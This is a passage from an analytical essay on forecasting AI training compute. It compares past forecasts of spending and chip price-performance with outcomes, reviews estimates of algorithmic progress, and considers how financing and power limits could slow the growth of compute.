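To forecast spending, many participants multiplied the cost of current projects by a modest factor. Those with higher forecasts asked how much a technology company could afford, or what governments had paid for their largest past projects, and assumed that spending would rise quickly towards that level. Cotra had used the second approach, estimating that a company could raise hundreds of billions of dollars for a transformative project by 2040 and would spend about $100 billion of that on the final training run.

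The failure of an earlier, much higher forecast also lent support to the low ones. In 2018 OpenAI had found that the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling every few months. One team calculated that, on this trend, the largest run of 2021 should have cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion. Because GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million, the team concluded that costs seemed to have flattened. But costs could have fallen short of the trend and still been growing.

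By then a newer analysis with more data had put the doubling time at about six months. Four years at that pace, starting from GPT-3 in 2020, gives 256 times as much compute. If the price of compute halves every 2.5 years, as Cotra assumed, the cost rises about 84-fold, to $390 million. This matches the estimate for GPT-4.5 only by luck. But even a nine-month doubling time would have given about $60 million, so the superforecasters' $35 million implied that growth had slowed sharply.

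Several teams expected cheaper chips and better algorithms to offset the growing size of models, so that budgets would level off or fall. They treated a model as a fixed purchase that gets cheaper over time. Developers have instead used the savings to train larger models, and have also increased their budgets.

One team took the Chinchilla study to mean that models were outgrowing the text available to train them, so it expected smaller models and less compute in the near term. It thought GPT-4 would probably not be significantly larger than Chinchilla. GPT-4 used almost 70 times as much training compute as GPT-3.

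Discussion didn't improve the experts' spending forecasts. A reader of Planned Obsolescence who looked up the tournament's full report found that experts started with much higher forecasts than superforecasters, then lowered them after talking to their teams. Superforecasters raised theirs, but by less. The experts who lowered their forecasts may have been deferring to people with better track records in forecasting geopolitics.

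One of the arguments for expecting low spending has proved more accurate. A team suggested that a single experiment might stay small even if total spending on AI training rose substantially. Something like this happened in 2025 with GPT-5's smaller training run. Meanwhile, OpenAI's spending on research and development compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion to $9 billion, according to Epoch AI. A forecaster could therefore be right about the largest run and badly wrong about a company's total compute.

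### How much the errors moved AI dates

When the organizers put the superforecasters' medians into Cotra's model and left her compute requirement unchanged, the median date for transformative AI moved from 2050 to about 2090. (Hadshar gives about 2080 for the same exercise.) The most aggressive set of inputs gave about 2065, and the most conservative gave a date after 2100. Slower growth in spending contributed most to the delay, followed by the slower fall in the price of compute.

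The delay would have been longer if the superforecasters had shared Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress. They expected the compute needed for a given result to halve every 1.6 years, faster than Cotra did. This comparison slightly overstates the gap between the forecasts, because the tournament question covered only ImageNet, while Cotra had slowed her forecast to allow for the difference between a benchmark and transformative AI. When the organizers made a similar adjustment, the superforecasters' halving time rose to 2.7 years, but the model's output hardly changed.

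Hadshar also tried the forecasts in Epoch AI's Direct Approach model.

| | Epoch AI's own inputs | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current cost of the largest run | $60 million | $35 million | $60 million |
| Yearly growth in spending | 34 to 91% | 6 to 11% | 6 to 20% |
| Median date for transformative AI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |

Spending growth again had the largest effect, with algorithmic progress close behind. The superforecasters expected algorithmic progress of 0.09 to 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, below Epoch AI's range of 0.21 to 0.65. Their forecast had looked optimistic only because Cotra's was even lower.

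In both models, a delay of about 30 or 40 years came largely from an assumption about spending that events contradicted within two years. The superforecasters' own AI dates should not necessarily move by that much, because most of their scepticism must have come from something other than compute. Asked directly after the tournament, they gave transformative AI a 3.75 percent chance by 2070, while Cotra's model with their inputs gave about 35 percent. The survey also defined transformative AI strictly, requiring the world economy to grow by more than 15 percent in a year.

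### Forecasts that were too high

The steepest forecast on record simply extends the trend OpenAI reported in 2018. A doubling time of 3.6 months means tenfold growth a year. One tournament team calculated that at this rate the largest run would cost $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, roughly 500 times what GPT-4.5 cost. Hardly anyone expected this. The team used the figure to show why the trend could last only a few more years, citing a note by AI Impacts. Danny Hernandez, who had helped discover the trend, told Koehler and colleagues in 2020 that in a century it might look like an aberration from the long-term trend of Moore's law.

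The 2018 finding influenced more serious forecasts. Cotra's forecast of a $1 billion training run by 2025 required spending to double about every six months, which she thought was consistent with the recent pace and with the resources of companies like Google. She also thought it quite likely that some developer would complete a run costing at least $20 million by the end of 2020 and another costing at least $80 million by the end of 2021. The known runs of those years cost far less, but Cotra was also counting unreleased models, and she guessed that the most expensive of those already cost several times as much as any published model.

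In 2022, after a fall in technology shares, Cotra said that a billion-dollar training run by 2025 had become a little less likely, but in 2023 she again said that it would probably happen. Grok 4 cost about half a billion dollars to train. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* tracks Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026, and the most expensive run in them still cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4. Companies disclose so little that a billion-dollar run could have gone unrecorded. In a 2024 analysis, Epoch AI found that training costs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and projected that they would pass $1 billion by 2027. If that projection is right, Cotra's forecast was about two years early.

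Older forecasts of chip prices are harder to score, because people now measure computation differently. Moravec expected a $1,000 personal computer to reach 10^13 operations a second by 2030. An H100 performs almost 10^15 a second at peak speed. Renting one for three years at $2 an hour costs about $53,000, or $1,000 for every 2 × 10^13 operations a second. Moravec's forecast has come true early, at least for the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses.

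Kurzweil was far too optimistic about the same quantity. In 1999 he predicted that by about 2020 a $1,000 computer would match the human brain, which he put at 2 × 10^16 calculations a second. The H100 figure is a thousandth of that. Kurzweil had extrapolated a curve whose doubling time kept getting shorter, but chips' clock speeds stalled in the mid-2000s. Designers kept improving price-performance by running more processors in parallel, but more slowly than he had expected.

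Users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, came much closer. The question *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training* asked for the largest training run by several dates. For one date before GPT-4, users gave a median of 16,980 petaFLOPS-days, 26 percent above the actual 13,500 (about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP). This was probably an easier test than the tournament, since users of such sites can keep revising their forecasts as news comes in.

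### Pessimism about AI, optimism about clean energy

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 tournament questions that have resolved so far, and the participants were much too hopeful about climate technology. This is evidence against the idea that people generally underestimate technology.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Result |
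|---|---|---|---|
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% chance | 8.6% chance | it did, in July 2025 |
| Cost of hydrogen from renewable electricity, 2024 | $4.50 per kg | $3.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air, 2024 | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

The domain experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters about both AI and climate, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate. Adjusting every forecast on the assumption that experts are too cautious about technology would have improved the AI forecasts and worsened the other two.

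Most participants would have done better by extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute found that individual forecasters failed to beat an algorithm that does this, partly because many of the questions concerned things that change slowly. The group medians were much more accurate than individuals, but they showed no sign of beating the algorithm either. Forecasters who extend a trend also have to choose the right one. For AI spending, extending the six-month doubling time would have worked well, but extending the 2018 trend would have failed badly.

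### Price-performance, spending and total compute

| Forecast | Made in | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec: 10^13 operations a second for $1,000 by 2030 | 1988 | 2 × 10^13 by the mid-2020s | too low |
| Kurzweil: 2 × 10^16 for $1,000 by about 2020 | 1999 | 2 × 10^13 by the mid-2020s | 1,000 times too high |
| 2018 trend: $200 billion run by 2023–24 | 2018 trend, extended in 2022 | $390 million in 2024 | 500 times too high |
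| Cotra: 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar in 2025 | 2020 | about 10^18 | 2.5 times too low |
| Cotra: $1 billion run by 2025 | 2020 | $490 million | 2 times too high |
| Cotra: 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar in 2025 | 2022 | about 10^18 | nearly 4 times too high |
| Superforecasters: $35 million run by 2024 | 2022 | $390 million | 11 times too low |
| Both tournament groups: $100–180 million run in 2030 | 2022 | $490 million by 2025 | already too low |
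| Metaculus: largest run of 16,980 petaFLOPS-days | before GPT-4 | 13,500 | 26% too high |

The price-performance figure of 10^18 FLOP per dollar is Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP divided by its cost of $490 million. It is a fair test of Cotra's forecasts because she allowed for rental prices and for chips running below their peak speed. Her almost tenfold correction in 2022 reflected a newer chip, bulk discounts and better utilization. Judged by Grok 4, that correction was too large, though a run on chips newer than the H100 would get more FLOP per dollar.

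The tournament instead asked about the retail price of a chip's speed. In the same units, the superforecasters' median for 2024 was 7 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar. The organizers compared this with an Epoch AI estimate for 2023, which was higher than Cotra's revised forecast and therefore more than five times the superforecasters' figure. But 7 × 10^17 is close to what xAI got per dollar. The superforecasters underestimated how much speed a dollar would buy at retail, but their starting price caused little error as an input to Cotra's model.

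The superforecasters expected the price of computation to halve every 4.1 years, which means that a dollar would buy 18 percent more computation each year. Cotra expected it to halve every 2.5 years, which means 32 percent more each year, close to the long-run average of 30 percent. The actual rate since 2023 has been 49 percent. The superforecasters have been too pessimistic so far, but their forecast runs to 2050, and three years of faster growth are too few to show whether it is wrong.

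The 500-fold overestimate and the 11-fold underestimate were both errors in forecasting spending. Chip prices depend on engineering that improves fairly steadily, whereas a few executives can decide to spend ten times as much on a training run. Forecasts of spending in 2030 differ even more widely. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that on current trends the largest models of that year will require investments of hundreds of billions of dollars, about a thousand times the tournament's figure. Part of the gap arises because an investment includes building the data center as well as using it for one run.

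The same distinction affects how to assess Cotra's forecast. Astral Codex Ten judged her spending forecast roughly accurate but noted that she had ignored the length of training runs. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. Longer runs must be counted separately if spending is measured by the price of the chips, but the rental cost used in the table already includes them, because a run that lasts twice as long costs twice as much.

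Total compute is spending multiplied by FLOP per dollar, so errors in the two forecasts can compound or cancel. Multiplying the superforecasters' 2024 medians for the two gives about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is roughly what OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2022 and half of what Google used for Gemini Ultra in 2023. If the price of compute halved every 4.1 years, even $180 million in 2030 would buy 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, less than xAI used for Grok 4 in 2025.

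Cotra's 2020 inputs give 4 × 10^26 FLOP of training compute for 2025, within about 20 percent of Grok 4's. She overestimated spending by nearly as much as she underestimated the computing power a dollar would buy, so the two errors almost canceled. In 2022 she raised her estimate of computing power per dollar but kept her spending estimate, which increased her forecast to 3.8 × 10^27 FLOP, nearly eight times too high.

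## Separating hardware gains from algorithmic gains

Algorithmic progress is the hardest part of effective compute to measure because researchers can't count it directly, as they can chips or FLOP, and have to infer it by comparing models. Their estimates for language models range from less than twofold to about 60-fold a year, largely because researchers measure different things.

### Fixed performance and fixed compute

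One approach is to hold performance fixed and track the compute needed to reach it. Hernandez's AlexNet study found that this compute fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year.

The other approach is to hold compute fixed and measure how much results improve. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 but scores far higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Epoch AI converted the difference into compute based on how scores had risen with compute among GPT models, which suggests an improvement of 2- to 5-fold a year. Researchers call this kind of improvement a compute-equivalent gain, meaning the factor by which someone using the old method would have to increase compute to match the new result.

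METR qualifies this definition by assuming that a team using the older methods has about three months to adapt them to the larger budget. Otherwise an old method could look bad merely because nobody had tuned it for such a large run.

The two approaches agree if a new method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. The curves for the old and new methods are then parallel on a graph of capability against the logarithm of compute, as most estimates assume.

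### Fitting a trend to many models

Few pairs of models match closely enough for a direct comparison, so researchers often fit a formula to many models at once. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used about 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They started with a scaling law for a model that has N parameters and learns from D tokens (words or pieces of words):

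loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its dataset became. The other two terms shrink as N and D grow. Ho and colleagues then treated each passing year as if it added parameters and data:

effective N = N × e^(n × years)

effective D = D × e^(d × years)

In the fit, n and d take the values that best explain why newer models beat older ones of the same size. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so n and d sum to the growth rate of algorithmic progress. In the preferred version, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, which is the source of the common figure of about threefold a year. Epoch AI later recalculated the uncertainty with updated data and got a 95 percent interval of 1.5- to 64-fold.

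The interval is wide partly because newer models also tend to be larger, which makes it hard to separate the effects of size and method. The formula also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill of MIT has argued that this assumption could make the estimate much too high or too low. The trend implies a 22,000-fold gain over nine years, but Ho and colleagues found no gain as large as 10,000-fold between models in their data.

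Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with the first problem by estimating the effect of compute separately. They placed 179 models on a single capability scale, using scores from 38 benchmarks, and assumed that:

capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

Here k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the methods. To estimate k, they compared models within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, since models of the same generation share a recipe but differ in size. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of:

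e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The same numbers imply that a developer who never increased training compute would still gain about 0.3 capability units a year, just over half the 0.55 units that frontier models gained. But k is very uncertain. The three generations, with four models each, imply gains of 4-, 5- and 20-fold a year, and the full range is 1 to 50.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* uses METR's time horizons to estimate that algorithmic progress increased effective compute about 3.5-fold a year. Between 2019 and 2025, time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. Among models built with the same methods, ten times more compute made the time horizon about 2.8 times longer. Effective compute must therefore have grown about 14-fold a year to produce the trend. Physical compute grew roughly 4-fold a year, which leaves a factor of about 3.5 for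 algorithms.

### Why the estimates differ

The 2024 estimate covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then train models further, for example with reinforcement learning, and a model's error in predicting ordinary text doesn't capture the benefit. This later training produced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI found that on some benchmarks they were as big an improvement as the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models.

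Anson Ho, the lead author of both studies, tried to include training done after pretraining in a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI. Ho's best guess was about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2- to 50-fold. This is a judgement, because companies publish too little about the compute they use after pretraining for anyone to measure it. Early reasoning models improved about as much as they would have with ten times more training compute, but that was a single jump, and nobody knows how often to expect another. These models also use more compute to answer each question, so part of the apparent saving is compute that has moved from training to use.

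The highest estimates of algorithmic progress are for developers catching up with the frontier. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, measured how quickly training compute shrank for the smallest run that could reach each of several scores on an index of ten benchmarks. The median reduction was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was 57-fold. Individual results ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold because each trend line included at most eight models.

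Such lines can easily give wrong estimates. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the improvement over a year would be 244-million-fold. A critic suspected that Scher's results also depended on Llama 3.1 and Grok 3, which had used a lot of compute for their level of capability. When Scher removed them, the average fell to 44-fold while the median stayed at 16-fold. After considering other evidence, Scher expected about a 20-fold improvement over the following year, with an 80 percent interval of 2- to 200-fold.

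Catching up is faster partly because of distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the abilities of the language model BERT with about 3 percent of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT itself. Distillation reduces the compute needed for an existing ability but doesn't give the leading developer a new one. Catch-up rates are therefore useful for predicting when smaller developers will match today's best models, but they are far too high for predicting when anyone will first build transformative AI.

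Better data may account for much of the progress in all these estimates. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, compares Llama 2, which was trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages, with Alibaba's Qwen3, which was trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Llama 2 would probably do better at recalling obscure forum posts from 2008, but no benchmark measures this.

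In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with every combination of seven model recipes and seven public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Moving from the oldest dataset to the newest was equivalent to using 12 times as much compute, while moving from the oldest recipe to the newest was equivalent to using 3.7 times as much. The two gains overlapped, so their combined effect was equivalent to about 15 times as much compute, or 1.57 times per year, rather than their product, 44 times.

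These experiments used at most 10^19 FLOP, about 50 million times less than Grok 4. Patel and Han think that carefully chosen data may help small models more than large ones, and that many new recipes were valuable mainly because they made huge training runs possible. Their benchmark also consisted of fairly easy questions, and different data would probably have worked better for coding tests.

Developers can also choose data that raises benchmark scores more than it improves everyday performance. Estimates based on benchmarks then overstate progress. Ho thinks the estimates should be only slightly lower, because models carry over some of what they learn to other tasks.

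### Calculating the share that comes from compute

If training compute grows by a factor of *c* each year and algorithms improve by a factor of *a*, then on a log scale:

compute's share = ln(*c*) ÷ [ln(*c*) + ln(*a*)]

With fivefold growth in compute and threefold algorithmic progress, the share is 1.61 ÷ (1.61 + 1.10), or 59 percent. With tenfold algorithmic progress it is 1.61 ÷ (1.61 + 2.30), or 41 percent. The table applies the formula to the main estimates, assuming fivefold growth in compute throughout.

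| Estimate | Algorithmic gain per year | Range | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small models | 1.57× | 1.49–1.65× | 78% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024, loss | about 3× | 1.5–64× | 59% |
| Time horizons, 2025 | 3.5× | 1.9–37× | 56% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, benchmarks | 6× | 1–50× | 47% |
| Epoch AI, 2026, best guess | 10× | 2–50× | 41% |

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project made a similar calculation in May 2025. Lifland used studies and comparisons between models to estimate an algorithmic gain of about fourfold a year, then raised the estimate to 6.3-fold to allow for methods that work better with more compute. Lifland put compute growth at 4.5-fold a year. Measured in natural logarithms, software's share of the combined growth is therefore 1.84 ÷ (1.84 + 1.50), or 55 percent.

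Compute's share includes spending, so it greatly overstates the contribution of better chips. Chip price-performance has recently improved 1.49-fold a year, which accounts for about 15 percent of the growth in effective compute if algorithms improve threefold a year, and 10 percent if they improve tenfold. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses growth of 1.5-fold for chips, 2.5-fold for investment and 3-fold for algorithms. The product is about 11, which the paper rounds down to 10. On a log scale, chips contribute 17 percent of this growth, investment 38 percent and algorithms 45 percent.

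### Methods that work better at larger scale

The share formula assumes that a better method would have cut the compute needed for a smaller training run by the same factor, but with many methods the saving depends on the size of the run. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives a hypothetical example of a method that is equivalent to doubling compute at 10^15 FLOP but to multiplying it by 1,000 at 10^25 FLOP.

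Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for such effects in the history of language models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They changed one component of a small Transformer at a time and measured how much each improvement reduced the compute needed. Most reduced it by less than a factor of 2. All the changes together, including the switch from older networks called LSTMs, reduced it by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate reductions.

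These gains were far too small to explain the 22,000-fold figure, so Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers in a range of sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold at an easy performance target to 29-fold at a harder one. They then extended the curves to about 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023:

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early Transformers | 352× |
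| Better balance of model size and data, after the Chinchilla study | 3.7× |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6× |
| Total | about 3,360× |

That is about 2.1-fold a year since 2012. The first two changes, whose benefits depend on scale, account for 88 percent of the total on a log scale. For a model trained with only 10^16 FLOP, progress over the same period might be just 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from ten years of Moore's law.

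A measured rate of progress can therefore depend on which old method the researcher picks for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers, which activate only part of the network for each token. The efficiency of these models improves by 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs, but does not improve relative to ordinary Transformers, because they are always twice as efficient.

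The extrapolation is long, since the largest models in these experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters. LSTMs might also have scaled better with as much tuning as Transformers have had. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data, and their total is still a factor of 6.5 short of 22,000. Ho also notes that AI improved in the year before the February 2026 essay without much growth in training compute, and better data seems a likelier explanation than methods that depend on scale. Still, the experiments are good evidence against the view, which Genewein and colleagues repeat, that algorithmic progress comes mostly from many small changes.

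Scale dependence can change the split considerably. Suppose the saving from existing methods doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, that saving grows 1.6-fold a year without any new methods. A researcher who measures threefold algorithmic progress should then credit a factor of 1.6 to compute and only 1.9 to new methods. On a log scale, compute's share of total progress would be 77 percent instead of 59 percent.

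### Compute for experiments

As Shulman pointed out in reply to Yudkowsky, researchers also use compute to find better methods. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* uses a standard economic model of research, in which algorithmic progress eventually settles at:

growth of algorithms = (λ ÷ β) × growth of experimental compute

Here λ measures how strongly research speeds up when experimental compute increases, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The growth rates are logarithmic. In this version compute is the only input, so hardware and spending ultimately drive all algorithmic progress.

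A second version adds researchers. Using estimates for OpenAI, it gives researchers a weight of 0.67 and compute 0.33, with λ ÷ β at about 0.95. OpenAI's staff had been growing 1.6-fold a year. If its experimental compute grew fourfold, like its total compute, the algorithmic growth rate would be:

0.95 × (0.33 × ln 4 + 0.67 × ln 1.6) ≈ 0.73

The resulting rate is about 2.1-fold a year. Although researchers have twice the weight of compute, compute accounts for nearly 60 percent of this rate because it grows much faster than the number of researchers. The result is lower than most measured rates, so the weights are probably only rough.

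Experts disagree about how much compute researchers need to develop better algorithms. Josephson, of the University of Chicago's XLab, argued in 2025 that the most valuable advances took a lot of compute to develop and verify. Josephson's team combined three methods that work at any scale and found a 3.5-fold gain on a small version of GPT-2. They used other studies to estimate the gain from methods that need scale, above all the Transformer, at 10- to 50-fold or more.

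Ryan Greenblatt, another AI researcher, replied that a method can help most at large scale and still be easy to find at small scale. Researchers first demonstrated the Transformer, mixture of experts and multi-query attention (a way of saving memory) with runs of about 10^19 FLOP or less, roughly a ten-millionth of the compute used in frontier runs. They could have predicted the larger benefits with careful scaling experiments. Josephson's team had also tested only one method that supposedly needed scale, multi-query attention, and had measured its effect on training, although it is meant to make finished models cheaper to run.

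Greenblatt makes a strong objection to the claim that only huge experiments produce big ideas, but still expects that algorithmic progress would be about half as fast with a fifth of the compute and the same researchers. Compute matters because companies run many experiments at once, and because some methods that work well in small models fail in large ones. Josephson adds that an experiment leading companies call small may now occupy hundreds of H100s. Ideas and researchers clearly matter, but the pace of algorithmic progress also depends on hardware.

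### Byrnes's objection to the common figures

Steven Byrnes thinks the usual estimates greatly exaggerate how much the learning algorithms themselves have improved. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), he guesses that, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, such improvements have raised efficiency by less than a factor of 10 since 2018, or about 30 percent a year. On this view, researchers quickly get close to the best results that their data and hardware allow.

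Byrnes attributes the 2024 threefold estimate mostly to scale dependence. If Transformers' advantage over LSTMs were ten times larger at 2025's scale than at 2018's, the statistical method would show an extra tenfold algorithmic gain even if nobody had improved Transformers in the meantime.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in 2025 that algorithms were improving about fourfold a year. Byrnes suspects that this estimate counts some hardware growth twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, and the difficulty of connecting them lowers utilization from 60 to 40 percent of peak speed. Engineers then get it back to 60 percent. They might reasonably call this a 1.5-fold improvement in software, but a forecast that already assumed 60 percent utilization for the new chips would then count the gain twice. The same can happen when engineers adapt training to a new chip's faster, less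 precise arithmetic, if the hardware figures already include the higher speed.

As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small open-source model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, while nanochat cost $73 seven years later, a fall of about 600-fold. Byrnes suggests this breakdown:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithms) × 2.5 (engineering) × 8 (data) = 600

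Excluding hardware gains leaves a 100-fold software gain, or 1.9-fold a year. This is well below the usual estimates, though it concerns a very small model. Byrnes chose the individual factors to show that the explanation could fit, and admits having no experience training language models.

Some of the disagreement is over definitions, since Byrnes leaves data out of the core category and most estimates include it. To predict how capable the next model will be, a forecaster needs to count both the core category and data. But the distinction affects how long progress can last, because developers can gain only so much from filtering the same web pages. The warning about double counting applies under either definition.

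### Making a forecast when the split is uncertain

Forecasters should take their figures for compute and algorithms from the same analysis where possible. The time-horizon estimate, for example, divides 14-fold growth in effective compute into a factor of 4 for hardware and spending and a factor of 3.5 for algorithms. Someone who thinks compute grew fivefold should lower the algorithmic factor to 2.8, because the observed progress hasn't changed. Keeping 3.5 would count part of that progress twice. Errors in the two figures therefore tend to cancel, and the combined trend is better known than either part.

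If compute and algorithms seem likely to keep improving at their recent pace, a forecaster can extend the combined trend without working out how much each contributes. The split matters when new evidence changes the expected growth of only one. Suppose a forecast assumes that compute grows threefold a year and that the target requires six more orders of magnitude of effective compute, but fivefold growth now looks more likely.

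| Assumption about algorithms | Wait at 3× compute growth | Wait at 5× | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10× a year, independent of compute | 4.1 years | 3.5 years | 0.5 years |
| 3× a year, independent of compute | 6.3 years | 5.1 years | 1.2 years |
| 3× a year at 5× compute growth, slowing in proportion to compute | 7.5 years | 5.1 years | 2.4 years |

The same news about hardware shifts the forecast date by anywhere from six months to more than two years, depending on what the forecaster assumes about algorithmic progress. Faster algorithmic progress makes the forecast earlier but also less sensitive to hardware corrections, unless much of that progress itself depends on compute. Because the evidence is so uncertain, a forecaster should run the calculation under several such assumptions and report the resulting range of dates.

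## Forecasting a slowdown in compute and its effect on dates

Calculations that assume training compute grows at a constant rate become unrealistic after a few years, because most of the growth comes from rising budgets. Grok 4's training run cost about $490 million in 2025. If the cost of the largest run kept growing 3.5-fold a year, it would reach about $260 billion in 2030 and more than $3 trillion in 2032. Unless AI transforms the economy first, growth has to slow before then. A forecaster therefore needs to estimate when growth will slow and by how much.

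### Why the chance of AI may peak and then fall

In a 2023 interview with Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, Carl Shulman argued that if AI needs some unknown amount of compute, developers were now much more likely to reach that amount in any given year than they were before 2010. The compute used to train AI systems had grown by perhaps 24 orders of magnitude since 1952. Slightly more than half of that growth came by 2010, and the rest came in the next 13 years, at about four times the earlier pace.

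Shulman's lower bound on the compute needed to build AI is that of a fruit fly that lives for a minute, which nobody could expect to be enough. His upper bound is the compute evolution used. Engineers should need less, since they can select for intelligence constantly and don't discard what a network has learned with every generation. Shulman spread his belief roughly evenly over the range in between, measured in orders of magnitude. He expected the current build-up in compute to cover about half of the remaining orders of magnitude in a decade or so, which puts about half of the probability in that decade, if people ever build AI.

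Suppose that AI is equally likely to arrive at any point in the next 20 orders of magnitude of compute growth. Compute grows by one order of magnitude a year for ten years, then by a third of an order of magnitude a year. The chance that AI arrives in the first year is 5 percent. If it hasn't arrived by the start of the tenth year, the chance for that year is 9 percent, because only 11 orders of magnitude remain. If it hasn't arrived by the end of that year, the chance for the eleventh year drops to 3.3 percent, and the median remaining wait is 15 years, compared with five if growth hadn't slowed.

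Shulman's argument depends on the even spread. A 2025 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu suggests counting major new abilities instead, such as playing complex games or using language. AI gained about one of these for every three orders of magnitude of compute. If it still lacks three, it needs nine more orders of magnitude, and the build-up will probably end long before that. Most of the probability would then fall in the slow years. Like the objection to Hanson, Shulman's argument depends on compute being what holds AI back. If it isn't, the yearly chance won't fall much when spending levels off.

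### Money

In *Financing the AI Buildout*, a Brookings Institution paper, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) estimates that one gigawatt of AI data center capacity costs about $41 billion, two-thirds of it for computing equipment. He projects that US developers will complete 183 gigawatts by 2032. Between 2025 and 2032 they would spend $10.3 trillion, including work on projects that finish later. That averages 3.6 percent of GDP a year, a larger share than the country invested in its canal, railroad, electrification or highway booms.

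Five large technology companies raised their capital spending from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025. Van Nieuwerburgh projects over $800 billion for 2026, which would exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects $770 billion for 2026 and more than $1 trillion for 2027. If spending kept growing 70 percent a year from $800 billion, it would reach $6.7 trillion in 2030. That would be almost a fifth of US GDP, which Van Nieuwerburgh's figures imply will average about $35 trillion over the period.

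Companies now have to borrow much of the money or lease from others who borrow it. Van Nieuwerburgh warns that the debt is often on the books of separate companies, where outsiders can't easily see it, and that repayment depends on a handful of tenants and on chips that quickly become obsolete. Because many of the loans depend on the same tenants, lenders could lose confidence in all of them at once. Spending might then fall abruptly instead of levelling off.

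Lenders have so far been willing to finance AI compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines Anthropic, which announced a $50 billion building plan in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Investors have since committed about $34.5 billion in loans for Google's TPU chips and $15.2 billion for five data centers. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute.

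But suppliers who profit from the deal have guaranteed much of this debt. Broadcom, which helps make the chips, promised to cover most losses on $30 billion of it, and Google partly guarantees the rent on the data centers. Lenders charged 5.75 percent interest on the largest guaranteed portion and 8.5 percent on the $4.5 billion without a guarantee, which also ranks behind the rest for repayment. The loans are therefore evidence of lenders' trust in Broadcom and Google as well as in Anthropic. The Information held a panel on AI financing with executives from three smaller cloud companies, Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, and its account of the panel describes capital as the main bottleneck. Companies like these depend on outside money to buy chips, so a shortage of capital may affect them sooner than it would affect Google.

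Investors will keep lending only if customers keep buying. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic didn't have enough servers for its paying customers, who were running into usage limits and outages. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size grows 3.4-fold a year, while demand for tokens grows about tenfold. At those rates, even a tenfold surplus of capacity would disappear in about two years. The demand figures are rough because they count tokens from small, cheap models together with tokens from large ones.

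A compute shortage gives companies a reason to build more data centers, but it also means they lose more sales for each chip they use for training instead of serving customers. Training compute could therefore grow more slowly even while total compute is still growing quickly.

### Power and construction

However much money is available, compute can grow only as fast as developers can put up buildings and connect them to power. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects developers to speed up. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Dylan Patel, October 2026) forecast that the world would add about 50 gigawatts of data center capacity in 2027, roughly as much as it had built in total by the end of 2024. Brad Gerstner of the investment firm Altimeter had called an earlier SemiAnalysis figure of 43 gigawatts too aggressive and guessed about 25, which he described as a hunch.

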